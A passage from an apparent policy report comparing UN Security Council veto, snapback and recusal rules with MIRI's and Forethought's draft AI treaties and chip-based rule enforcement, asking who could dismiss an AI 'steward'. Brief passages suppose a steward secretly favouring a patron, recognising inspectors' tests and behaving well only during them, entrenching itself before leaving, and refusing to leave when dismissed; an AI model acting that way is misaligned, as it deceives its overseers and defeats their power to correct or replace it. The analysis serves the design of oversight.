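| After a complaint, authority lapses unless the council votes to continue it | The steward goes soon after a complaint | End the steward's authority whenever someone entitled to complain does so | Iran's sanctions relief |

The favoured power can keep the agency in charge only under the first rule. Under the other two, a rival could dismiss even an agency that had treated everyone fairly, perhaps because the agency had refused it a favour.

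Changing the default also changes whom a steward has to please. An agency with open-ended authority can concentrate on pleasing one veto-holder, while an agency that needs renewal has to satisfy all five. It might do this by serving all states equally well, or it could give the five great powers early warning of flaws in their computer networks but not the other 188 UN members. Every veto-holder would then have a reason to renew the agency's mandate, and states without vetoes could end it only if seven of those on the council withheld their votes.

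The snapback is the most tempting model for AI because it lets a steward work without constant votes on its future. But a complaint followed by a single veto could remove any steward within a month. The drafters could make removal harder by requiring complaints from several states, or a finding by independent inspectors that the steward had broken a specific rule. They would also have to settle who counts as a participant and who decides whether a complaint is valid. The 2020 dispute was about the first question and the 2025 dispute was largely about the second, and Resolution 2231 did not assign anyone to decide either.

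### Expiry dates, limits on renewals and caretakers

An expiry date prevents a single patron from using its veto to keep a steward in place. The main weakness is that every veto-holder can demand concessions at each renewal. From 2014 the Security Council authorised UN aid convoys to enter Syria for limited periods without the Syrian government's consent. Russia, the government's patron, used the renewals in 2020 to cut the number of border crossings from four to one, and in July 2023 it vetoed another extension. A great power could similarly demand, at each renewal of an AI steward's mandate, that the steward inspect fewer of that power's laboratories.

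Longer terms would give veto-holders fewer such opportunities, but they would also keep a bad steward in place longer. A ten-year term may be reasonable for governing a territory, but it would be very long for AI, because the systems a steward controlled at the end would have little in common with those it received at the start. A term of two or three years, with a complaints procedure for emergencies, would fit the pace of the technology better, though it would mean more bargaining.

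A limit on renewals removes a steward that keeps every veto-holder happy and so always wins another term. A two-term limit, for example, would force it to leave whatever the council thought of it. Italy's trusteeship over Somaliland had an even stricter limit of one ten-year term. But such a rule removes excellent stewards along with bad ones. A steward in its last term also has less reason to behave well, and an AI steward might use that time to make its successor depend on it.

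Resolution 2231 put the same ten-year limit on the snapback as on Iran's obligations under the resolution. The European states therefore had to use the snapback before 18 October 2025, and Iran's partners could hope to delay them until it expired. A treaty on AI should also keep its complaints procedure in force at least until the last steward has handed everything over.

Neither device helps if nobody is ready to take over. If hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the steward's systems, few governments will let its authority lapse and risk a sudden shutdown. Even its strongest critics might vote to renew it, and the expiry date would then protect it almost as well as a patron could. A caretaker makes a lapse safe enough for governments to allow. It could keep existing services running and preserve the steward's logs, without training more capable models or changing who has access to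 them.

The founding treaty would have to name the caretaker in advance, since a council that cannot agree on a steward is unlikely to agree quickly on a substitute. The caretaker would also need an end date. UNMIK was a kind of caretaker, and its founders expected it to hand over to institutions "established under a political settlement", but they did not provide for a failure to reach a settlement. If the council has not chosen a new steward within, say, six months, the choice could pass to a body without vetoes, such as an assembly of all member states.

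A caretaker with narrow powers would suit some countries better than others. A great power with strong AI companies of its own might prefer an international agency that can't train new models, and so veto every candidate to replace the caretaker. Passing the choice to another body would limit how long it could block a replacement.

Whatever the treaty's rules, a patron could refuse to accept that a steward's authority had lapsed, as Russia and China refused to accept the return of sanctions, and keep the steward's data centres on its own territory running. A caretaker could reduce this danger if it already had up-to-date copies of the models and enough computing power in other countries to run them. The other members could then move their hospitals and banks to the caretaker's systems on the day the mandate expired, without the patron's cooperation.

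## The rule that an interested member must not vote

Expiry dates and caretakers limit what a veto can do, but a council member with a stake in the outcome can still vote on it. A recusal rule would take away that member's vote and leave the veto intact in every other case. The UN Charter has such a rule in the last clause of Article 27(3), but a Security Council member last clearly followed it in 1960.

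### What the clause covers

Under the clause, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" when the Council takes a decision under Chapter VI or Article 52(3) of the Charter. Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, lets the Council investigate a dispute or recommend talks, arbitration or a court. Article 52(3) concerns settlement through regional organisations. The duty applies to every member, but it matters mainly for the five permanent ones, because an elected member cannot block a decision alone.

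The clause doesn't apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council orders sanctions or military force. During wartime negotiations, Britain and the United States wanted a broader rule, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case, while the Soviet Union opposed any limit on the veto. Under their compromise, a great power can veto coercive measures against itself but is not supposed to stop the Council from looking into its disputes.

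Removing an AI steward against its will is closer to coercion than to mediation. So if the drafters of an AI treaty copied the UN clause word for word, a great power with a stake in the steward would have to abstain from the vote on investigating the steward but could still veto its removal.

Even within Chapter VI, the duty to abstain depends on terms that the Charter does not define. Wouters and Ruys (2005), in *Security Council Reform*, explain that the duty applies only when the Council is dealing with a "dispute" rather than a "situation", and only to a member that is a "party" to the dispute, which means more than having an interest in it. In 1948 a General Assembly committee proposed that a dispute exists when a state is accused of breaking its obligations or endangering peace and contests the accusation.

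South Africa argued before the International Court of Justice that some Security Council members should have abstained from voting on Namibia as parties to the dispute. The Court replied in its 1971 opinion that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation", and that South Africa had not asked it to treat the matter as a dispute. Chappell and Svoboda (2022) infer in *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* that the Council's choice of label may matter more than the facts. In the Council's early years, some members were already avoiding the word "dispute" so that nobody would expect them to abstain.

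It is also unclear who decides whether a member must abstain. In 1982 Panama asked the Council's president to rule on whether the parties to the Falklands dispute could vote. The British delegate said the draft fell under Chapter VII, and the president seems to have accepted this. In 1992 Libya objected to Britain, France and the United States voting on a resolution about the bombing of airliners. The president, who was the British delegate, made no formal ruling.

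The Council could settle such a question by a vote, but it would first have to decide whether that vote was procedural. The permanent members have long claimed a veto over that decision too, which diplomats call the "double veto". It may mean, as Chappell and Svoboda put it, that "all roads lead to a veto", although nobody has used it since 1959.

### How members stopped abstaining

According to Security Council Report, the official record of the Council's practice contains eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The lawyer Enrico Milano counted sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Such totals depend on how cases are counted. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) counts individual votes and finds eleven British abstentions in 1947 on a single question, Egypt's complaint against Britain.

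In 1960 Argentina, then an elected member of the Security Council, complained that Israeli agents had seized the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. It cited Article 27(3) and did not vote on the resolution, which passed.

The permanent members have been much less willing to stand aside when they had something to lose. The table lists vetoes they cast in disputes to which they were arguably parties. Wouters and Ruys take the first eight from a longer list by the lawyer Yehuda Blum. The later ones come from Chappell and Svoboda and from Security Council Report.

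| Year | Member | Subject of the vetoed text |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Soviet Union | The dispute over Berlin |
| 1968 | Soviet Union | Its invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| 1973 | United States | The status of the Panama Canal |
| 1976 | France | The island of Mayotte, which the Comoros claimed |
| 1983 | Soviet Union | Its shooting down of a South Korean airliner |
| 1986 | United States | Its air attacks on Libya |
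| 1989 | United States | Its invasion of Panama |
| 1990 | United States | Its troops' entry into the Nicaraguan ambassador's residence in Panama |
| 2009 | Russia | UN observers in Georgia |
| 2014 | Russia | The referendum in Crimea |
| 2022 | Russia | Its invasion of Ukraine, and later its referendums there (two drafts) |
| 2025 | Russia | Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the terms of a just peace (two amendments) |

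Some of these texts may have fallen outside Chapter VI, but the 2014 case was unusually clear because the draft on Crimea used the word "dispute". No Council member objected to Russia's vote. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, or did not want to challenge Russia without wider support. The other four permanent members may have feared that someone would later question their own right to vote. The United States had particular reason to worry because it had cast four of the first eight vetoes in the table.

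In January 2022, shortly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a journalist asked the American ambassador to the UN whether Russia had to abstain, and she declined to comment. After Russia's veto on 25 February, Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained "as a party to a dispute". But under the Council's practice, members have to raise the question before a vote.

Abstaining also achieves little if another permanent member will cast the veto. In March 1947 Britain did not vote on its complaint about mines that had damaged two of its warships off Albania. The Soviet Union, Albania's ally, was not a party to the dispute, and it vetoed the draft resolution. In 1989 Britain and France joined the United States in vetoing a draft resolution on Panama, so it would have failed even if the United States had abstained.

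### Has the duty lapsed?

After France vetoed a draft resolution on Mayotte in 1976, four countries questioned its right to vote. The French delegate answered that he could list many similar cases in which members had used their vetoes unchallenged. This is a serious legal argument because the way states apply a treaty can change its meaning if it shows that they agree on the new meaning. The International Court had accepted similar reasoning in 1971, when it held that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. In 2014 Security Council Report wrote that obligatory abstentions seemed to have "vanished under a tacit agreement".

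Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that the duty is still legally valid and that no such agreement exists. This seems the stronger view, since states have kept protesting. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which calls for adherence to Article 27(3). In November 2025 nine states outside the Council, some speaking for larger groups, asked its members to obey the rule, but no member joined the request.

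Even if the duty to abstain is valid, breaching it must have a consequence. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the rule must not count. To apply this, the Council's president would have to declare a resolution adopted despite a great power's vote against it, and enough other members would have to accept this as a precedent for their own cases. *Das Veto in eigener Sache*, a German article on vetoes in a state's own case, finds the consequences of a breach unclear and recommends that the General Assembly ask for an advisory opinion.

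Kato suggests that the draft resolution itself could be used to decide who the parties are. Security Council Report suggests that the draft should also mention Chapter VI. Both ideas would reduce argument about whether the duty to abstain applies, but a permanent member could still vote no and insist that its vote counted.

### Ways round a veto

The General Assembly created the "Uniting for Peace" procedure in 1950, after Soviet vetoes blocked the Council from acting on the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly with any nine votes, because the referral is procedural. The Council has done this eight times, most recently after Russia's veto of February 2022. The Assembly has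 started the procedure itself five times.

The Assembly can only recommend action, so the result depends on who supports it. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed drafts on the Suez crisis, and the Council referred the matter to the Assembly over their objections. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent a peacekeeping force, and the two countries withdrew within weeks, largely because the United States put heavy financial pressure on them. The session on Ukraine led to an international register of war damage in The Hague, but Russia did not withdraw. If a patron vetoed the removal of an AI steward, the Assembly could urge states to stop supplying the steward with chips, but could not order them to.

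In April 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262, which requires it to hold a debate after each veto unless it meets in an emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the effort, and France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. These three gave up little, since France and Britain had not used the veto since 1989 and the Assembly already debated Israel, the subject of most American vetoes.

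The member that cast the veto may speak first in the debate. It isn't required to speak, but by early 2026 every such member had. The resolution also invites the Council to send a report on the veto. The report on a Russian veto in September 2022 was a single page that only recounted the procedure, according to Peters in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto*. She argues that the debates make casting a veto slightly less attractive, because even a hypocritical state has to defend its vote in terms of the general interest. This hasn't been enough to make vetoes rare. The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025, and the Council's worst year for vetoes since 1986 came two years after the resolution.

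Voluntary codes discourage permanent members from using their vetoes in certain cases. Under a code from 2015, states promise not to vote against any "credible" draft resolution to prevent or stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Of the 130 member states that support it, only France and Britain are permanent members. A similar declaration by France and Mexico has 107 supporters, of which France is the only permanent member. In September 2022 the United States said that it would refrain from using its veto except in "rare, extraordinary situations", and it cast five vetoes in 2024 and 2025.

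The code and the declaration would apply to an AI steward only if its conduct led to mass atrocities. Drafters could write a similar promise for votes on removal, but a patron that broke the promise would keep its vote.

The African Union, Italy and others have supported a stronger proposal, under which a draft would fail only if two permanent members voted against it. Wouters and Ruys report that vetoes had defeated a little over 200 drafts by the end of 2004, but only 27 of those had faced two or more vetoes. Under this rule, the American text on Western Sahara would have passed in October 2026, because only Russia vetoed it. The draft on the Iran sanctions panel, which Russia and China both vetoed, would still have failed, as would the ten on South Africa that three members vetoed.

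Uruguay and Colombia proposed letting two thirds of the General Assembly override a veto. Mexico wanted to leave some decisions, including the choice of Secretary-General, to the Assembly alone. Mexico's idea would be easy to adapt to dismissing an AI steward. Unlike the debates and codes, these proposals would let a decision take effect against a permanent member's wishes, so they would require amending the Charter.

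### Why the five control any amendment

Under Article 108 of the Charter, two thirds of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, must adopt an amendment. States including all five permanent members must then ratify it. Any of the five can therefore stop an amendment by not ratifying it, without having to cast an unpopular vote.

Permanent members sometimes accept changes they did not vote for. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council, without changing the permanent members' vetoes. France and the Soviet Union voted against the amendment and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified it by 1965.

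Some campaigners hope to begin with a conference to review the whole Charter. WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109* points out that two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, with no veto. But any amendments it recommended would still need ratification by all five permanent members.

If a new AI treaty created its own council, its drafters could include a recusal rule from the start without amending the Charter. They would still have to persuade the leading AI powers to sign, and those states would know that the rule was likely to apply to them.

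### A recusal rule for AI

The Charter's clause leaves the Council to argue about who is a party after a dispute has begun. An AI treaty could identify the interested states in advance, using facts that an auditor can check. In plain words, the rule might read:

1. Every six months, an independent auditor publishes a list of interested states for each steward.
2. A state is on the list if it is the steward itself, if the steward or its parent company is incorporated there, if a tenth or more of the steward's computing power is on its territory, or if its government and companies provide a tenth or more of the steward's money.
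3. An interested state may vote to remove the steward but not to keep it. This applies at every stage, from opening an investigation to enforcing a dismissal.
4. The last list before a complaint decides who may vote. A state can challenge the list in court, but the list stands until the court rules.
5. Removal needs three fifths of the council's members, leaving out any interested state that stands aside. Members that are not on the list keep their vetoes.

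The council would not have to decide whether it faced a dispute or a situation, and the rule would apply to coercive measures too. The fifth point also prevents abstentions from making removal harder. A Security Council draft needs nine votes even if several members have to abstain. On this council, if two of fifteen members had to abstain, eight of the other thirteen could remove the steward unless one of them used a veto.

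An interested state can vote for removal. Otherwise, a steward could disqualify its strongest critics from voting by building data centres in their countries. A host government might support removal because it wants the computers for itself, but it would still have to persuade most of the council.

The table applies the rule to some real and imagined cases.

| Steward | Who protects it | Would the rule stop them? |
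|---|---|---|
| The United States in the Pacific Islands | The United States | Yes, because it is the steward |
| A company incorporated in one permanent member, with large data centres in another | Both states | Yes |
| South Africa in Namibia | Britain, France and the United States | Probably not, unless investment by their companies reached a tenth of the steward's money |
| The agency in the opening story | The great power that received better answers | No, if it neither hosts nor funds much of the agency |

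The rule works best when everyone already knows about a member's interest. In 1947 Warren Austin admitted that the United States was both a party to the matter and a member of the council deciding it, so no auditor had to discover its interest. The agency's patron in the opening story is harder to catch because the rule covers what a state gives a steward, and this patron benefits from what the steward secretly gives it.

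A broader standard in legal theory would cover this patron. Peters, in *Power, Procedures and Periphery*, discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Security Council owes the international community duties like those of a trustee. On this view, a permanent member that vetoes a resolution out of self-interest breaks a "duty of non-exploitation". But it is hard to prove why a state voted as it did. Britain, France and the United States, for example, gave respectable reasons for protecting South Africa.

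It would be easier to check what the steward did. Inspectors could send it the same requests from different countries, compare the answers, and add any state that got much better service to the list. But the steward might recognise the tests and treat everyone equally during them. The inspectors would also come under great pressure, because one finding could take away a great power's veto. If weak evidence were enough, a hostile majority might use the inspectors to silence a state that had received no favours. But requiring conclusive proof would probably let the patron keep its vote until long after the steward should have been removed.

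According to *In Hindsight*, Council members have discussed whether the duty to abstain should cover states that give a party "substantial diplomatic, political and military support". This broader definition of an interested member might have covered some of South Africa's protectors, but the Council never adopted it.

The drafters could instead combine the recusal rule with a requirement for two vetoes. A single hidden patron would then need another permanent member that was not on the list to join its veto. That would be hard for a patron with no close partner among the permanent members, but much easier for Russia or China, since Russia has joined every veto China has cast since 2007.

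## Draft AI treaties and who could dismiss whom under them

A recusal rule takes votes away from the states that an AI treaty most needs, and two detailed recent drafts don't include one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, would give the United States and China a veto each. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, would give the United States 52% of the equity, and of the votes attached to it, in a joint project to build advanced AI. No government has adopted either draft, and both organisations expect some of the details to be wrong. But the voting rules are specific enough to work out who could dismiss a steward and who could block the dismissal.

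### MIRI's council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers had already used for some strong models by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building.

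A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the monitoring. It could also pause a training run, decide which training methods are acceptable and allow exceptions to the ban. These powers make it the closest thing to a steward in the draft, although companies and governments would still own the AI systems.

An Executive Council sits above the technical body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Other signatories have no vote. The Council can invite some of them to its discussions, and they can suggest amendments, which it may ignore. The Council's "proactive" decisions all require consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body.

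The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them early. The draft gives no separate voting rule for recall, but dismissal would almost certainly count as a proactive decision, so both states would have to agree. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) supports this reading by describing the Council as performing its functions "by unanimous consensus".

Suppose a Director-General keeps approving exceptions that help Chinese laboratories. If the United States proposes a recall and China refuses, the Director-General stays. However, the United States can veto each exception and refuse a second term when the four-year term ends. China's power to block a recall therefore protects the Director-General much less than a veto on the UN Security Council would protect an agency with no end date.

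The arrangement is weakest against omissions by the Director-General. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both states unfiltered. If it left out a report on a suspicious Chinese data centre, the United States would have no decision to veto. American intelligence might discover the omission, but China could still block the Director-General's recall.

Refusing the Director-General a second term could leave the post empty, because a new appointment needs consensus too and the article on the Council and the technical body does not provide for an acting head. A state that wanted weaker monitoring could reject every candidate. The treaty gives its emergency powers to the Director-General personally, so nobody could use them while the post was empty.

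### A Director-General whom a majority dismissed

Scher and colleagues borrow several procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2002 the member states of the organisation that runs that treaty dismissed its director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The United States had insisted on his removal, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case against Saddam Hussein.

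The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. No member had a veto, and China was one of the seven that voted against. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful because it violated the independence of an international official.

Under MIRI's rule, China could have kept Bustani in office. His case is a good argument for requiring consensus, because a great power can organise a majority against an honest official. Requiring consensus also lets a great power protect a dishonest official, though a fixed term limits the damage. A fixed term would not have helped Bustani, who was less than a year into his second term when he was removed.

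### Thirty days of emergency powers

AI could change faster than two rival governments can negotiate, so the Director-General could immediately lower the treaty's limit on training operations, without asking the Council, if waiting would create a security risk. For example, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would be much too high if someone found a way to train a dangerous system with a tenth of the usual computing power. The same power covers the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of the research that the treaty restricts.

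An emergency change lasts for thirty days. After that it needs the Council's approval, and either member can refuse. A state whose companies would gain from the old limit therefore has to accept the new one for only a month.

A Council member may be able to block an emergency change before its thirty days are up. Each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not clearly exempt emergency changes. The emergency clause says that they "remain in effect for thirty days", but the commentary says that the technical body's rapid decisions must survive a veto by any Council member. If the veto applies from the first day, the Director-General can act while the two governments are still deciding, but cannot overrule either of them.

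The clause also does not forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. If the general veto did not apply during the thirty days, a Director-General with one state's support could renew an emergency rule every month, and the other state could neither cancel it nor get the official recalled. The drafters could close both gaps by adding a sentence for each.

### When a Council member is the violator

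The two states with the most advanced AI are also the most capable of breaking the treaty. If China suspects the United States of running a secret training project, it first sends a formal notice. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. China can then ask the Council to order a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site or rule that a violation has taken place.

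Inspections need the Council's consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. A ruling on a violation presumably needs consensus too. According to MIRI's summary, the Council may act as a neutral arbitrator in such disputes. It could be neutral if Brazil accused India, but not if one of the Council's two members accused the other.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of a 41-state council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This is a rare example of great powers accepting a recusal rule and giving up a veto over inspections of their own territory. However, no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rules went untested in that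 period.

China could still respond without the Council's help. It could run its own intelligence operation, which the treaty forbids other states to obstruct. It could also hold up American AI work, because any training run above 10²² operations in any member country needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. This power would not stop a hidden training run, because the government hiding it would not ask for approval.

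China's last resort would be a "Protective Action" under the draft. Any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act to stop them, including by cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. It should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured response.

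The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. But a finding that an attack was unjustified would presumably need consensus too, so China could veto such a finding about its own attack. The consensus requirement thus protects Council members from censure for attacks they carry out, as well as from inspection when they are suspects.

The MIRI draft gives states a legal right to act against a violator without waiting for a vote, which critics of the Baruch Plan expected states to do anyway. This makes a patron's veto less useful to a violator in a smaller country, because China could block an inspection there but could not make an American strike unlawful. The two Council members are both nuclear powers, so a strike by one on the other's data centre could start a war, and each would know that the other was reluctant to risk one. A strike can also only destroy a steward's systems, not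 transfer them to a successor.

### Why MIRI chose consensus

Scher and colleagues say that the Council's membership reflects who has power over AI now. They think no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that a coalition led by the two could draw in nearly every other country. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states to join only if it suits their security and economic interests. The draft therefore leaves the countries concerned to bargain over who else might get a seat.

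A small Council is more practical because fewer governments have to approve each change. It also gives a Director-General who wants to avoid recall fewer governments to turn to for protection. Expanding the Council from two members to six under the same rules would add four potential protectors, each of which could also veto the technical body's decisions.

Consensus protects the treaty as well as its officials. Amendments need the agreement of every Council member, and the drafters see this as a strength because it makes the limits on training hard to relax when companies or voters grow impatient. Since the treaty has no end date, any one member can keep those limits in place by blocking an amendment, as the drafters intended. They also mention the opposite danger, that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. The remedy for this is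 a veto over the technical body.

An earlier draft treaty, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relied less on vetoes. Under Article IV, an international agency could allow exceptions to the training ban if two thirds of its Executive Council agreed. Under the later text, the technical body can allow them unless any Council member objects. On a two-member council, the earlier rule would also require both members to agree, but on a larger council a two-thirds majority could overrule a patron.

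A state that cannot get the Director-General recalled could leave the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, the Soviet-American agreement to cut nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement. That treaty ran for 15 years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. MIRI's draft uses almost the same wording but requires twelve months' notice. The departing state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

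That makes threats to leave less credible, as intended. It also leaves a state that distrusts the Director-General with little choice but to wait for the term to end. The drafters admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for building it jointly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and is sure many of the specifics are wrong.

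The founders would be nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI for the project. Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are American-owned. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission, so any company hired would be a steward with a near-monopoly.

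Votes depend on equity, which the draft treaty in the appendix divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", which means roughly those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member;
- 23% for sale, in stages, to other countries and to companies.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The appendix lists the choice of company as a major decision, along with the values the AI should have, the release of models, amendments to the treaty and the enforcement of its rules.

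If every other member wanted to replace the company because it gave the US government better service than it gave anyone else, they could not do so while the United States objected. Together they hold 48% of the equity, and they need 66.7%. The treaty does not mention a veto, but any member with more than a third of the votes has a de facto veto over major decisions, and the United States has more than half.

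No other country is likely to get a veto. Forethought would encourage China to join but does not expect Washington to accept it as a founder. As a non-founder, China could own at most the 23% that is for sale and a small part of the 10%. That is less than a third, so it would need partners to block anything.

Forethought prefers this design to a UN-led project partly because it is less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. That is true for most decisions, but an attempt to dismiss a company that the United States wants to keep would fail, just as it would if the United States vetoed it in the Council.

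### How company shareholders change the count

Companies can buy equity in the project but get no votes. This limits corporate power, but it also increases the weight of everyone who votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two thirds.

The treaty also leaves unclear whether the countries that receive the reserved 10% would vote. It ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. Forethought wants a board made up of countries with more than 1% of the investment, but if every country were in good standing, even India, the most populous, would receive only about 0.9% from the reserve.

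| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Equity with votes | US share of votes | Two thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points to give the United States two thirds of the vote if the reserved 10% is counted, but only 12 if it isn't.

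The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold equity presumably carries no votes. If so, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes and could choose the first developer alone. Once other countries had bought their shares, the American share could fall to 52%. Replacing the developer would then require both American consent and support from other countries.

In Forethought's main text, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), a safeguard that the treaty in the appendix omits. Under this rule, the United States would have to persuade five other founders before it could dismiss or appoint a developer, however much equity companies bought. This would prevent some wrongful removals, such as Washington dismissing a company for refusing it a favour, but would do nothing about wrongful retention, because the rule only adds a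 condition for acting and the United States can still block action with its 52%.

The two texts also differ in their examples of major decisions. The main text lists the AI's values, the release of models and decisions to deploy them, but not the choice of company. If a final treaty also left out that choice, it would be an ordinary decision, and the United States could hire and fire the developer on its own. Neither text specifies who settles a dispute over whether a decision is major. If a simple majority settled it, the United States could decide that too, much as permanent members of the Security Council once did with the "double veto".

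A contract with an end date would help the other members more than a change in the shares. Suppose the company's contract ran for three years and renewal counted as a major decision. The United States would then need two thirds of the votes to keep the company, and with 52% it would be almost 15 points short. The other eight founders could supply exactly 15, for a total of 67%. If one medium-sized founder such as Japan refused, the United States would have to find votes among the newer members.

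### The precedent of Intelsat

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value.

Intelsat also had a steward with a strong patron. The American company Comsat managed the system and began with about 61% of the votes. Other members disliked this, and the founding agreement had promised talks on permanent terms. Those talks produced a 1971 treaty that capped any member's share of the vote at 40% and gradually moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff. The United States had to agree to the new terms.

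Forethought copies this two-stage approach. Its treaty is interim, and members would have to make a permanent one within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The draft has no provision for what happens if they fail to agree. If the interim terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% by rejecting every alternative.

The United States also had reasons to compromise in 1971 that might not apply to AGI. A satellite network is worth more when more countries use it, and Comsat's satellites could not design their own replacements. Five years after AGI, a country that controlled most of the project might need its partners much less.

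Forethought is aware of this danger, so it wants every founder to have access to shut-off switches in the data centres and to hold part of the encrypted models. It defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join. Without such a deal, it thinks, the United States would most likely dominate AI anyway, through its companies or a national project, so an American share of 52% with some limits is better for other countries than having no share themselves. Forethought hopes that these countries could bargain for the deal by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment. They might later use the same threat to press for a developer's dismissal when they lacked the votes to force it.

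Weighted votes would cause similar trouble under the plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes that private companies build AGI and sell their shares around the world. One commenter thought this could work only if existing holdings were heavily diluted or redistributed, so that voting rights did not end up with a few early shareholders. Any scheme that ties votes to investment favours whoever already has a large stake, which may well be the steward or its patron.

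### Rules built into chips

A dismissed steward might refuse to leave, and a patron might refuse to recognise the dismissal. Chips that enforce the rules themselves could make such refusals less useful. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that each sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor. It would check every job against a set of rules and block forbidden ones, such as training a model above a certain size that has not passed safety tests.

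Someone has to be able to update the rules as AI develops. In the basic version, manufacturers would build into each chip the digital keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them, so each approver would have a veto. Smaller states could share a key and act as one approver.

The main alternative is *k*-of-*n* voting, in which new rules need *k* of the *n* total votes and some states may have more votes than others. A state can block a change alone if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, because the other states then have fewer than *k*. If a chip agreement had 100 votes and required 67, a state would need at least 34 to have a de facto veto.

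Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on being approvers or having enough votes to block changes. Nobody knows how to guarantee that future rules will be neutral. A majority could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either over a political quarrel or to make that country share its technology. Gromyko had a similar fear in 1946, but it is stronger here because the rule would take effect inside the country's own data centres, without inspectors or soldiers.

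They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since it could prevent one country from gaining too much power. States might accept such a rule if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. Middle powers seem more likely to accept it than the United States or China, which can already guess that they would be the targets.

Requiring every approver's signature makes safety restrictions harder to adopt. A new restriction takes effect only once the most risk-tolerant approver agrees to it, and the more approvers there are, the more risk-tolerant that one is likely to be.

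Aarne and Petrie write about rules for chips in general. They don't discuss dismissing a steward, but the same mechanism could be used for that. If the rules let only one international agency train the largest models, replacing that agency would require new rules, which the state backing the agency could refuse to sign.

Under the proposal, each set of rules lasts perhaps three months, and then the chips lock unless enough approvers sign an extension. The number of signatures needed determines whom the system protects.

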